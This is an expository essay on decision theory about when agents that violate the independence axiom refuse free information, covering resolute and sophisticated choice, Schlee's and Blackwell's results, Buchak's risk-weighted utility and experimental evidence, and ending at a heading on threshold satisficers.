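The resolute agent and Machina's agent behave alike here, but they have different preferences once the wheel has stopped. What Machina's agent does on green depends on how much of the wheel was green. If it was 90%, ticket A was worth 4,000 × w(0.72) ≈ 2,189 before the spin and ticket B was worth 3,000 × w(0.90) ≈ 2,135, so the agent takes the gamble. If it was 95%, the values were about 2,303 and 2,380, so the agent takes the sure 3,000. The options that remain on green are the same in both cases, so a consequentialist with the same weights would take the 3,000 both times.

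### Why an agent that can carry out any plan never loses by learning

The resolute agent's willingness to watch is an instance of a general result with a short proof. Let V be the agent's initial ranking of lotteries. V can be any ranking, whether or not it satisfies independence.

Without the information, the agent chooses an act a and gets a lottery L(a). With the information, it chooses a plan d, which names an act for every result it might learn, and gets a lottery L(d). One possible plan is to choose a whatever the result. The information is free and the agent cares only about final probabilities, so this plan gives exactly L(a). Every lottery that was available without the information is therefore still available with it, and the best of a larger set cannot be worse than the best of a smaller one:

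max over plans of V(L(d)) ≥ max over acts of V(L(a)).

Unlike Good's proof, this one doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that the agent will follow its plan. A sophisticated agent can count as options only the plans it predicts it will follow, which at the wheel do not include "take ticket A whatever happens".

With one wheel, the two sides of the inequality are equal, since watching gives the agent no new lotteries. When each ticket has its own wheel, a planner gains. The sophisticated agent valued seeing both wheels at 1,337, because it would take ticket B whenever ticket B's wheel stopped on green. A resolute agent can plan to take ticket A when both wheels stop on green. This gives it a 20% chance of 4,000 and an 18.75% chance of 3,000, which is worth

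3,000 × w(0.3875) + 1,000 × w(0.20) ≈ 3,000 × 0.3637 + 1,000 × 0.2608 ≈ 1,352.

In this case both agents want the information, but it is worth slightly more to the resolute agent (309), which can keep to any plan, than to the sophisticated one (294).

### What consequentialism and dynamic consistency imply together

The resolute agent and Machina's agent are dynamically consistent, but the naive agent is not, since it departs from its plan. The sophisticated agent never abandons a plan it has adopted, but only because it rules out the plans it would later abandon, and the best plan may be among them.

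An agent that is consequentialist and also follows its best plan has no room to violate independence. This result comes from the economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short version of the argument, which runs as follows in the notation used here:

1. Offered a choice between A and B, the agent takes B.
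2. Now put the same choice behind a chance event. With probability p the agent reaches it, and otherwise it gets C. By consequentialism, it still takes B if it gets there.
3. By dynamic consistency, what it does there is part of its best plan. So at the outset, the plan that ends in B must be at least as good as the plan that ends in A: pB + (1 − p)C ⪰ pA + (1 − p)C.

This is the independence axiom, and with continuity it makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser. Hammond's own condition is more general. He requires that the results of an agent's behaviour depend only on which results are feasible, not on the shape of the tree. From this he derives both independence and the existence of a preference ordering, which the short version assumes. According to *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), Hammond has since replaced consequentialism with "prerationality", which applies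 to an agent's preferences conditional on different events.

Anyone who wants to defend a violation of independence must therefore give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Gul and Lantto asked how much of consequentialism an agent could keep if it always follows its best plan. Their weaker version of consequentialism covers only choice points where the agent has no new options and can still get a lottery that was optimal at the start. Choosing that lottery must then still be optimal. The agent cannot be disappointed, because its best option is still available, or elated, because every option was available from the start.

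They also considered a condition on how an agent solves a decision tree, which they illustrated with a journey to work. Suppose someone finds two plans for Monday equally good and better than any other. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. If this person can settle the rainy and sunny cases separately, then driving if it rains and walking if it's sunny must be just as good a plan.

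Gul and Lantto proved that the two conditions are equivalent, given dynamic consistency, continuity and a preference for better chances of better prizes. Each then holds exactly when preferences satisfy betweenness, which means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Expected-utility maximisers satisfy betweenness, and so do some agents that violate independence.

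The agent at the wheel is indifferent between 2,430 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, but it would pay to avoid a coin toss between them. The toss gives it a 90% chance of at least 2,430 and a 40% chance of 1,570 more. The agent weights these chances at 0.7117 and 0.3700, so it values the toss at 2,430 × 0.7117 + 1,570 × 0.3700 ≈ 2,310. Gul and Lantto's conditions therefore rule out this agent's preferences, though for a different reason from Wakker's. They don't determine what an agent with such preferences should do at the wheel. On green, the agent can choose 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. It could not have secured either of these before the spin, so the weaker version of consequentialism does not apply.

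### Whether past risks should count

Machina objected that arguments like Hammond's are circular. Someone who violates independence thinks the value of one branch of a gamble can depend on the others. Consequentialism requires this person to ignore the other branches once chance has ruled them out, which imposes the same separation between branches that they reject. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, Machina says that a risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. Similarly, someone who has just eaten a dessert may not want another, even though the first one is gone.

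His best-known example, which Gustafsson retells, is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. She tosses the coin, and it lands heads, which means the treat goes to Abigail. If the mother ignored the toss because it was over, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. Instead she gives the treat to Abigail, which seems reasonable.

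Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so the outcomes include how the child was chosen as well as which child gets the treat. Abigail getting it after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once we describe the outcomes this way, the mother can choose by considering only what is still possible, and she has no reason to toss again. Gul and Lantto also set the example aside, because they think it is about fairness and is less informative about rational behaviour under risk.

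This reply seems right about the mother, and it means her case gives less support to violators in general. The outcomes at the wheel are sums of money, and it's hard to see what would correspond to fairness there. If the agent would feel worse about losing a sure 3,000 than about losing a long shot, we can add that feeling to the outcomes, but then the agent may not be violating independence. Machina answered this move with the warning about unwieldy outcomes that Wakker later repeated. That warning is a good reason to prefer a theory with simple outcomes, but it doesn't show that a past risk should affect a choice about money.

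### Gustafsson's case against the violators

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, tries to show, without mentioning information, that preferences like those at the wheel are irrational. His argument has two premises. The first is that, at any point it could reach, a rational agent does not follow a plan if it prefers what another available plan would give it. The second is that rational preferences never force an agent to break a requirement of rationality.

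Suppose the agent has to watch the wheel and then pick a ticket. If it will take ticket B on green, it breaks the first premise before the spin, when it prefers the plan to take ticket A. If it will take ticket A on green, it breaks the first premise after the spin, when it prefers ticket B. Either way it breaks the first premise, so by the second premise its preferences are irrational.

With two more assumptions, Gustafsson extends the argument to the Allais preferences, which don't include a direct comparison of A and B. The assumptions are that a person who prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some small cost, and that a gamble is worse if every prize in it is worse. We can see how this works with the hundred tickets from the Stanford Encyclopedia's version. A coin decides which of the two choices a person will face, and in each case they give up a dollar to get the option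 they prefer:

| | Tickets | Preferred options, less $1 | Opposite options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | $2,399 | $0 |
| Heads | 2 to 34 | $2,399 | $2,500 |
| Heads | 35 to 100 | $2,399 | $2,400 |
| Tails | 1 | −$1 | $2,400 |
| Tails | 2 to 34 | $2,499 | $2,400 |
| Tails | 35 to 100 | −$1 | $0 |

Swapping the heads and tails entries in the last column for tickets 1 to 34 leaves the probabilities unchanged, because heads and tails are equally likely. After the swap, every prize in that column is exactly one dollar more than the one beside it. The person should therefore prefer, before the toss, the plan of taking the opposite option each time, yet after the toss they pay a dollar to do the reverse.

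Machina's agent can avoid this problem because it prefers ticket A when the wheel lands on green, so it can follow the same plan before and after the spin. Gustafsson's argument works only if the agent ranks the tickets on green as it would have ranked them without a wheel, which is the consequentialist assumption again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he states this assumption explicitly and calls it decision-tree separability.

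The resolute agent escapes instead by not acting on its preference for ticket B. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could do this and rejects them all. If the agent takes ticket A while preferring ticket B, it acts against a preference that takes into account everything it cares about. It adopted the plan to get a 20% chance of 4,000 rather than a 25% chance of 3,000, and neither is still available. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it escaped only by giving up the ones that made it exploitable. Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If adopting the plan left it unable to take ticket B, the decision tree omitted an option that the agent had at the outset, and someone could charge for that option.

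An agent might keep to its plans because it cares about doing so, either as an ordinary preference or as a preference about its preferences. Gustafsson sees no reason to care about an old plan for its own sake. On the mildest account, an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help at the wheel, because the agent prefers ticket B there.

The point about extra options counts strongly against using resolve to answer Wakker, who stipulates that the agent cannot fix its later choice. The charge of irrationality is more open to dispute. *On The Independence Axiom* compares resolute choice to keeping any commitment that was worth making but has become burdensome. Everyday commitments usually involve other people, though, and nobody else is relying on the agent to take ticket A. The proof that a planner never loses by learning applies to any agent that will in fact keep to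 its plan, whether or not doing so is rational.

The sophisticated agent accepts all four assumptions and is worse off as a result. *On The Independence Axiom* considers such agents safe from exploitation, because they never adopt a plan that they will abandon. Gustafsson describes a trade that suggests otherwise. Suppose the agent holds ticket A, and a trader will offer to swap it for ticket B if the wheel stops on green. Before the spin, the trader offers to stay away for a small fee. The agent knows that it would accept the swap, and it prefers ticket A minus the fee to ticket B, so it pays. It could have kept ticket A for free by turning down the swap. This is Wakker's game, with the trader's later offer in place of the view of the wheel.

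Whether this is exploitation depends on whether the agent could have turned down the swap. If it could have, it paid for something it already had. A defender of the agent can reply that it correctly predicted it would accept the swap, so it needed the protection it paid for. On this view, anyone who thinks it reasonable to refuse to watch should probably think it reasonable to pay the trader too.

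### What people do

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Rotterdam in which 157 subjects bet on the colour of a card for a prize of €10. The first bag held 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in a mix secretly chosen by another participant. People who are averse to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) tend to bet on red, because they know its probability.

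The second bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 of them red. The odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Someone who named blue for odd and yellow for even avoided the ambiguity, because they would win on exactly 67 cards however many blue and yellow cards there were. The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. If it was odd, a subject with this combination now had a bet on blue, whose chances were unknown. A dynamically consistent subject would stay with blue, whereas an ambiguity-averse consequentialist would ignore what might have happened with an even card and switch to red, as they had with the first bag.

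Of all the subjects, 66.2% were dynamically consistent and 73.2% were consequentialist. Of the 51 who were averse to ambiguity, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The difference was larger among the ambiguity-averse subjects who had first chosen a combination of blue and yellow, of whom 17 switched to red and only 4 kept their original choice.

The 66.2% figure probably overstates how many people keep to their plans. Forty-three subjects named red for both odd and even cards, a plan that wins on 66 cards instead of 67, and an ambiguity-averse person who does this has no reason to switch later. If their choices aren't counted as dynamically consistent, the figure falls to 38.9%. An earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, in which subjects only imagined receiving the news, found 32.2%.

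These results suggest that people are more likely to ignore past risks than to stick to a plan, which fits Wakker's assumption better than it fits McClennen's or Machina's agent. But the probabilities were unknown, unlike those at the wheel, and each choice affected expected winnings by only about five cents. The subjects also didn't know that they would receive news and choose again, so they couldn't have foreseen a switch and refused the news. On Hill's account, a plan covers only the situations a person expects to face, so a subject who switched to red was not necessarily inconsistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling subjects about the second choice in advance, which would help to distinguish naive, resolute and sophisticated subjects.

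## Perfect, partial and unusable information

The agent that refuses to watch the wheel would accept a fuller report. Suppose someone offers to tell it, before it picks a ticket, whether the wheel stops on green and also whether ticket A's gamble would win. The agent can then take ticket A when the wheel is green and the gamble would win, which has probability 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20. It can take ticket B when the wheel is green but the gamble would lose, which has probability 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05. So it gets 4,000 with probability 0.20, 3,000 with probability 0.05, and nothing otherwise. With the same decision weights as before, this is worth

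3,000 × w(0.25) + 1,000 × w(0.20) ≈ 872 + 261 = 1,133.

Picking a ticket without any information was worth 1,043, so the full report has a value of 90. The report on the wheel alone had a value of −171. The full report helps for a reason that doesn't depend on the weights. With it, the agent gets 4,000 whenever ticket A would have paid, and also gets 3,000 on some of the occasions when ticket A would have paid nothing.

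### Schlee's proposition

Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proved that the same holds for nearly every agent that violates independence, provided the information is perfect. Perfect information removes all uncertainty about what each option would yield. Schlee makes three background assumptions:

- A continuous function V gives the value of every lottery.
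- Lotteries with the same final probabilities have the same value.
- A prize is worth the same to the agent whatever lottery it came from. This is the form that consequentialism takes here, and u(z) stands for the worth of prize z.

The proposition concerns a fourth condition, weak dominance, which applies to any two lotteries that assign prizes to the same states with the same probabilities. If the first lottery's prize is at least as good as the second's in every state, weak dominance requires the first lottery to be at least as good overall. Given the three background assumptions, an agent's preferences satisfy weak dominance if and only if perfect information never has negative value for that agent.

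The first half of the proof resembles the proof of Good's theorem. Let a* be the act the agent would choose without information. An agent with perfect information knows the state, so it compares prizes and takes the best one. Since a* is still available, the prize it takes in each state is at least as good as the prize a* would have given there. By weak dominance, the resulting lottery of prizes is at least as good as the lottery from a*.

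For the other half, suppose that weak dominance fails. Then there are two lotteries, z and z′, with the same probabilities, such that z′ gives a prize at least as good in every state but V(z′) < V(z). An agent choosing between them without information takes z. With perfect information, it takes the prize from z′ in every state (assuming that it does so when the two prizes tie). Learning the state therefore leaves it with z′, which it values less than z beforehand, so it refuses to learn the state.

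An agent that dislikes spread too much can be in this position. Suppose it values a lottery at its average payoff minus one and a half times its standard deviation. One option pays nothing, and the other pays 1 if a coin lands tails and 11 if it lands heads, for an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent values the second option at 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, so it chooses the first. If it saw how the coin landed before choosing, it would take the second option either way and get 1 or 11. Before seeing the coin, it values that prospect at −1.5, which is less than the 0 it gets by choosing without looking, so it prefers not to see the coin.

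Few people would defend that agent, and this is the strength of Schlee's result. The most widely used alternatives to expected utility, including Tversky and Kahneman's theory for known probabilities, satisfy weak dominance. Once the agent knows everything, it has only sure prizes to compare. Wakker's refusals come from a change in how the agent ranks two gambles, and here no gambles remain. (A threshold satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected value reaches a fixed threshold, can breach Schlee's conditions.)

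Schlee thought this partly answered Wakker's objection to theories without independence, though he agreed that it would be better if no free information had negative value. The answer does seem only partial. A medical test or a market survey usually leaves some uncertainty about how each option would turn out, so Schlee's guarantee doesn't cover most of the information people can actually get.

### How partial information can mislead

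The philosopher Lara Buchak explained in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that partial information is risky because even true evidence can lead someone to a worse choice than they would have made without it. On her account, looking for evidence is irrational when the chance of being misled in this way outweighs the chance of being guided correctly.

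*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example of true but misleading evidence. The weather is sunny, windy or rainy, with equal probabilities, and someone must decide whether to stay in. The utilities below are Pettigrew's, except that going out in the sun is worth 15 instead of 14, to avoid a tie later.

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
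| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 15 | 6 | 1 |

Going out has an expected utility of 22/3 ≈ 7.3, so an expected-utility maximiser stays in, for 8. Suppose the agent can learn whether it is raining. If there is no rain, going out has an expected utility of (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5, so the agent goes. It then gets 6 instead of 8 if the day is windy, but 15 instead of 8 if it is sunny. With the information, the agent's expected utility is (15 + 6 + 8)/3 ≈ 9.7, so the information is worth about 1.7 despite the risk of being misled.

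Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows an agent to give that risk more weight. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst, O₁, to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u(O₁) + r(chance of O₂ or better) × [u(O₂) − u(O₁)] + r(chance of O₃ or better) × [u(O₃) − u(O₂)] + …

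The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement, so the agent gives worse outcomes more weight than expected utility does. The formula has the same structure as Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains, but they meant theirs to describe how people choose. Buchak holds that rational people can differ in how they take risk into account, just as they can differ in what they value.

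*Rational Faith and Justified Belief* applies the idea to the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet has utility −3, staying dry without an umbrella has utility 3, and carrying one has utility 1. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 3 = 1.2, which is higher than the utility of 1 from carrying it. With r(p) = p², leaving it at home is worth −3 + 0.49 × 6 = −0.06, so the agent takes the umbrella.

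In the weather example, the agent with r(p) = p² also stays in if it has no information. If it learns that it isn't raining, going out is worth 6 + (1/2)² × 9 = 8.25, so it goes. Before it learns anything, it therefore faces equal chances of 6, 8 and 15, which it values at

6 + (2/3)² × 2 + (1/3)² × 7 ≈ 7.67.

This is less than the 8 it can get by staying in, so the information has a value of about −0.33. The chance of gaining 7 on a sunny day adds 7/9 ≈ 0.78, but the chance of losing 2 on a windy day subtracts 10/9 ≈ 1.11. With perfect information, the agent would avoid that loss by going out only in the sun, and it would value that prospect at 8 + (1/3)² × 7 ≈ 8.78.

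*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) connects the theory to the Allais preferences, again with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money. One option pays $1,000 whichever of a hundred tickets is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values the second option at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so it takes the sure $1,000. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, the values become 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1 and 0.10² × 2,000 = 20, so the agent prefers the second option.

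Suppose that in the first of these choices the agent can learn whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2,000 ≈ 1,653, so the agent gives up the sure $1,000. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Learning therefore amounts to choosing the gamble from the start, and the value of the information is 990.1 − 1,000 = −9.9. The information leaves the agent worse off only if it holds ticket 1, which has a 1% chance, but the agent cares a great deal about the difference between 99% and certainty.

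The same agent would be willing to watch the wheel. It prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, which it values at 0.64 × 4,000 = 2,560. It also prefers a 25% chance of 3,000, which it values at 187.5, to a 20% chance of 4,000, which it values at 160. It picks ticket B whether or not it watches, because it squares probabilities and the wheel therefore divides the values of both tickets by 16. Which information an agent refuses thus depends on how it violates independence.

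Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might be sensible in practice but still a failing in someone who wants to know the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow dispute this, arguing that if caution is rational in pursuing money or comfort, it should also be rational in pursuing accurate beliefs. They show that a person who applies Buchak's rule to the accuracy of their own beliefs will sometimes do better by refusing evidence. They leave open whether to accept this result or reject that kind of caution.

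Buchak also uses the theory to explain faith, religious or otherwise. On her account, having faith in something means being willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence. For example, a man who has faith in his wife's fidelity commits to the marriage without hiring a private detective. She thinks this kind of faith tends to be rational when the person already has a good deal of evidence. Her account makes some refusals of information seem more familiar and respectable.

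### Better experiments that are worth less

An expected-utility maximiser can rank some sources of information without knowing what decision it will face. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible. He defined an experiment as anything that produces a signal, with a stated chance of each signal in each state of the world. One experiment is at least as informative as another if we could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first's signals, without looking at the state. A blurred copy of an X-ray is less informative than the original in this sense. Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as informative as another exactly when it is at least as valuable to every expected-utility maximiser in every decision. Pettigrew credits Hosiasson with the earlier result that, for noise-free information, learning the answer to a finer question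 is never worth less than learning the answer to a coarser one.

Ronald Hilton showed in 1990 that Blackwell's theorem fails in Machina's generalisation of expected utility, which drops independence. For example, suppose the agent can't see the wheel but can see a lamp. The lamp always lights when the wheel stops on green, and lights by mistake on one in 27 of the other spins. It lights with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/27 = 5/18, so when it is lit, the probability of green is (1/4)/(5/18) = 0.9.

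When the lamp is lit, the agent therefore faces the same two gambles as with an unspun wheel that is 90% green, and it prefers ticket A. It would also have picked ticket A without the lamp. With perfect reliability, the agent would be certain of green when the lamp lit up, and it would switch to ticket B.

| What the agent learns before choosing | What it takes on green | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|
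| Nothing | Ticket A | 1,043 |
| The unreliable lamp | Ticket A | 1,043 |
| Whether the wheel stops on green | Ticket B | 872 |
| The wheel and the result of ticket A's gamble | The better ticket | 1,133 |

Each row is at least as informative as the one above it, so by Blackwell's theorem the values should never fall. Instead, they fall by 171 and then rise by 261. If the agent had to consult a lamp, the agent would pay for the lamp to be slightly faulty.

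The last row is the highest for a reason that doesn't depend on these numbers. Whatever an agent does with partial information, perfect information lets it get a prize at least as good in every state. So if it satisfies weak dominance and cares only about final probabilities, it values perfect information at least as highly as any partial information. Information can still make it worse off, but only if it might have to choose before learning everything.

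### Information that cannot change a choice

In all these refusals, the agent expects the information to change what it does. Suppose instead that it already holds ticket A and can't exchange it. Someone offers to tell it whether the wheel stopped on green, an hour before it learns whether the gamble won. If the agent cares only about final probabilities, this news has zero value, because the agent has a 20% chance of 4,000 whether or not it hears the news.

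Many people aren't indifferent to this kind of news. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies agents that would rather learn everything at once. It gives the example of an anxious student who wants an exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait than hear the marks question by question.

Dillenberger's agents don't accept reduction of compound lotteries. They value a lottery one stage at a time, replacing each later lottery with a sure sum they consider equally good. They don't care when they learn the outcome, as long as they learn it all at once. Such an agent prefers one-shot resolution if it considers every one-stage lottery at least as good as any two-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

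He links this preference to a weaker version of the independence axiom, which he calls negative certainty independence. If an agent finds a gamble at least as good as a sure sum, this ranking must hold after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Mixing can make the sure sum relatively less attractive, because it is no longer sure, but never more attractive. The axiom therefore permits an agent to prefer ticket A before the spin and the sure 3,000 once green comes up, but forbids the opposite pattern.

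Dillenberger proves that an agent of this kind prefers one-shot resolution if and only if it satisfies the axiom. The argument that the axiom is sufficient starts with a two-stage lottery in which a sure sum has replaced each later gamble. The agent finds each sum exactly as good as its gamble when it compares the two alone, so by the axiom, putting the gamble back into the mixture leaves the whole at least as good as before. Putting all the gambles back, one at a time, gives the one-stage lottery, which must therefore be at least as good as the two-stage one. Conversely, if the axiom fails for some gamble, placing that gamble behind a chance event gives a two-stage lottery that the agent strictly prefers to the one-stage version.

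The economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, one of Dillenberger's examples, makes this concrete. For a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing, with utility equal to money, Gul's formula works out as

value = px / (1 + β(1 − p)),

where β measures how much the agent minds disappointment. Let β be 0.5. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200/1.1 ≈ 2,909, less than a sure 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 800/1.4 ≈ 571, more than the 750/1.375 ≈ 545 from a 25% chance of 3,000. So this agent has the usual Allais-type preferences.

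Now suppose the agent holds ticket A and can't exchange it. If it hears only the final result, the ticket is worth 571. If it hears about the wheel first, it faces a 25% chance of something worth 2,909, which it values at 727/1.375 ≈ 529. It would pay up to 42 to avoid hearing about the wheel first, although the news can't affect anything it does. The ticket is worth less in two stages because the agent has two chances to be disappointed.

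These losses can be very large when the news arrives in many small pieces. For a broad class of preferences, Dillenberger shows that we can split any gamble into enough stages to bring its value as close as we like to the value of getting the worst prize for certain.

The link between Allais-type choices and dislike of gradual news doesn't always hold, however. Dillenberger proves that neither Buchak's rule nor Tversky and Kahneman's can satisfy his axiom everywhere unless it reduces to expected utility. His counterexample uses the same function as before, r(p) = p². A coin toss decides whether the agent gets 1 for certain or a chance of 1/√2 (about 71%) of winning 2. That chance is worth (1/√2)² × 2 = 1, so the gamble is worth 1 if the agent hears the coin toss first. If the agent hears only the final prize, it has an 85.4% chance of at least 1 and a 35.4% chance of 2, worth 0.854² + 0.354²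 ≈ 0.85, so it would pay to hear the news in two steps.

Dillenberger also considers agents that can act on what they learn. Schlee's proposition compares perfect information with none. In 1995, Zvi Safra and Eyal Sulganik asked whether any agents that value gambles stage by stage but reject expected utility also always rank perfect information above partial information. Dillenberger shows that they do exactly when they prefer one-shot resolution. Perfect information benefits these agents because it lets them choose the best option in every state and resolves all the uncertainty at once.

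The evidence for the axiom is better than the evidence about news. The 3,000/4,000 problem comes from a questionnaire that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Of 95 subjects, 80% chose the sure 3,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000, and more than half made both choices. When John Conlisk later replicated Allais's questions, 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility, but only 16 of those 119 did so in the direction the axiom forbids. But the common pattern reverses when the outcomes are losses, so the axiom doesn't describe people's choices in general.

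In one experiment that Dillenberger reviews, subjects were asked to commit to the same investment for three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result after every draw invested significantly less than those who would hear only the final result. In another, by Yoram Halevy, about 40% of subjects fitted a model of the kind Dillenberger uses, and they priced a lottery that resolved gradually below equivalent lotteries that resolved in one step.

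Some people want information they can't use. *Paying For Confidence* (2010) reports an experiment in which people facing a risky decision paid to learn how likely their choice was to be the best one, even though the answer wouldn't change it. The paper attributes this to a wish to feel more confident in the decision.

Wakker's mechanism needs a choice that the news would change, so a good test of his claim has to offer people information they could act on. If people refuse or pay for news they can't use, their behavior is evidence about whether they accept reduction or what else they want from information, but not evidence for Wakker's mechanism.

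### When the probabilities are unknown

The nearest experiment of that kind concerns ambiguity, where people don't know the probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that agents with imprecise probabilities may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives a simple example. Two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the marbles are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

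Before the coin lands, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other. The bet is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". An agent that judges each option by its worst expected value, like Hill's investor, will then decline the bet and get 0. It foresees this, so it would pay anything less than 1 not to learn which urn was picked.

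Bradley and Steele regard paying to avoid free evidence as irrational, but they don't want to give up imprecise probabilities. They favour a more permissive rule that excludes only dominated options, and they prove that it never requires an agent to pay for ignorance. The rule still allows such payments, so it falls short of what Wakker wanted from a theory of rational choice. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, instead looks for a replacement for Good's theorem in the idea that a rational agent should defer to its better-informed self.

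*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* distinguishes two meanings of the value of information when probabilities are imprecise. One is the value to an agent that follows a particular decision rule. The other is the range of values that ordinary expected utility gives across the admissible probabilities. For the urns, let x be the proportion of black marbles in the first urn. If x is between 1/4 and 3/4, an expected-utility maximiser bets regardless of which urn it hears about, so the information is worth nothing. If x is 0, it bets only if it hears about the second urn, where it is sure to win 3. It then expects 1.5 instead of 1, so the information is worth 0.5. The values range from 0 to 0.5, but the agent that judges by the worst case values the same information at −1.

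The figure of −1 assumes that the agent decides afresh after it hears which urn it is. The 2026 paper instead compares complete policies before the agent learns anything. One such policy, to bet whatever the coin shows, is worth 1, as before, so the information has a value of 0 on this definition. This is the resolute agent's position, and it works for the same reason. The paper proves that perfect information never has negative value under the worst-case rule, even without this assumption, because the best option in each state is the same whatever the probabilities are.

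Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people would give up money to avoid information in a similar situation. Their 115 subjects, at the University of Heidelberg, considered two urns, each with 21 balls:

- five green balls marked 1
- five blue balls marked 2
- eleven balls that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in an unknown mix.

For the first urn, subjects bet on the number of a ball without knowing its colour. One bet paid €10 if the number was 1 or 2, and the other paid €10 if it was 3 or 4. A losing bet paid €4. The chances of winning were known to be 10/21 and 11/21. For the second urn, subjects chose between the same two bets after learning the ball's colour, and every payoff was €0.50 higher. Knowing the colour made the chances unclear. If the ball was green, the first bet's chance of winning could be anywhere from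 5/16 to 1, depending on how many green balls were marked 3.

Subjects then chose between the bet they had picked for the first urn and the one they had picked for the second. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks green and blue equally likely among the eleven balls would take the second, since the information does no harm and the payoff is higher. But 71 of the 115 subjects (61.7%) took the first, giving up €0.50 for a bet made without the information. Someone who judges by the worst case, and thinks that between four and seven of the eleven balls are green, would need a bonus of at least €0.48 to accept the information.

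Two further questions measured attitudes to ambiguity. Of the 39 ambiguity-averse subjects, 76.9% put a negative value on the information. This correlation supports the explanation that people avoided the second urn because its chances were unclear. However, only 30 of the 71 subjects who gave up the money were ambiguity-averse by this measure. Most of the others were neutral, and under the theory, a neutral person has no reason to pay. Two questions may be too few to classify people reliably, or some subjects may have had another reason to prefer the first urn.

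The design also differs from an offer of information because subjects couldn't refuse to hear it. The experimenters announced the colour of the ball from the second urn before anyone made a choice. Subjects then chose between a bet on a ball whose colour they knew and a bet on one whose colour they didn't. Kops and Pasichnichenko treat this as a choice about information because the two urns were otherwise alike and the bets treated green and blue in the same way. This assumption is reasonable, and the subjects' estimates of the number of green balls in each urn gave no evidence against it.

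*Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), the published version of the study, explains the result by the loss of a hedge. A bet on 3 or 4 wins on all eleven uncertain balls, so their mix doesn't matter until the colour is known. The paper reports that a dislike of complexity, which Wakker had worried about, can't reproduce the result. The experiment still tests attitudes to ambiguity, not the independence axiom for lotteries with stated probabilities. A direct test of Wakker's claim would use a wheel with a known green portion and let people decide whether to watch it before they picked a ticket.

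## The expected-value threshold satisficer and how it violates independence

The agent at the wheel violates independence because it gives probabilities uneven weights. An agent can also violate the axiom while taking every probability at face value, if it stops caring about expected value above a certain level. A threshold satisficer accepts any option whose expected value reaches a fixed threshold t, and takes the highest expected value if none does. It ranks lotteries by

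V(X) = min(E[X], t),

where E[X] is the expected value of lottery X. With t = 9, lotteries with expected values of 7, 9 and 50 get the values 7, 9 and 9. The agent is indifferent between the last two, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which of them it takes. A full definition must therefore include a tie-breaking rule, which settles the agent's choice among acceptable options.

### Why AI safety writers considered it

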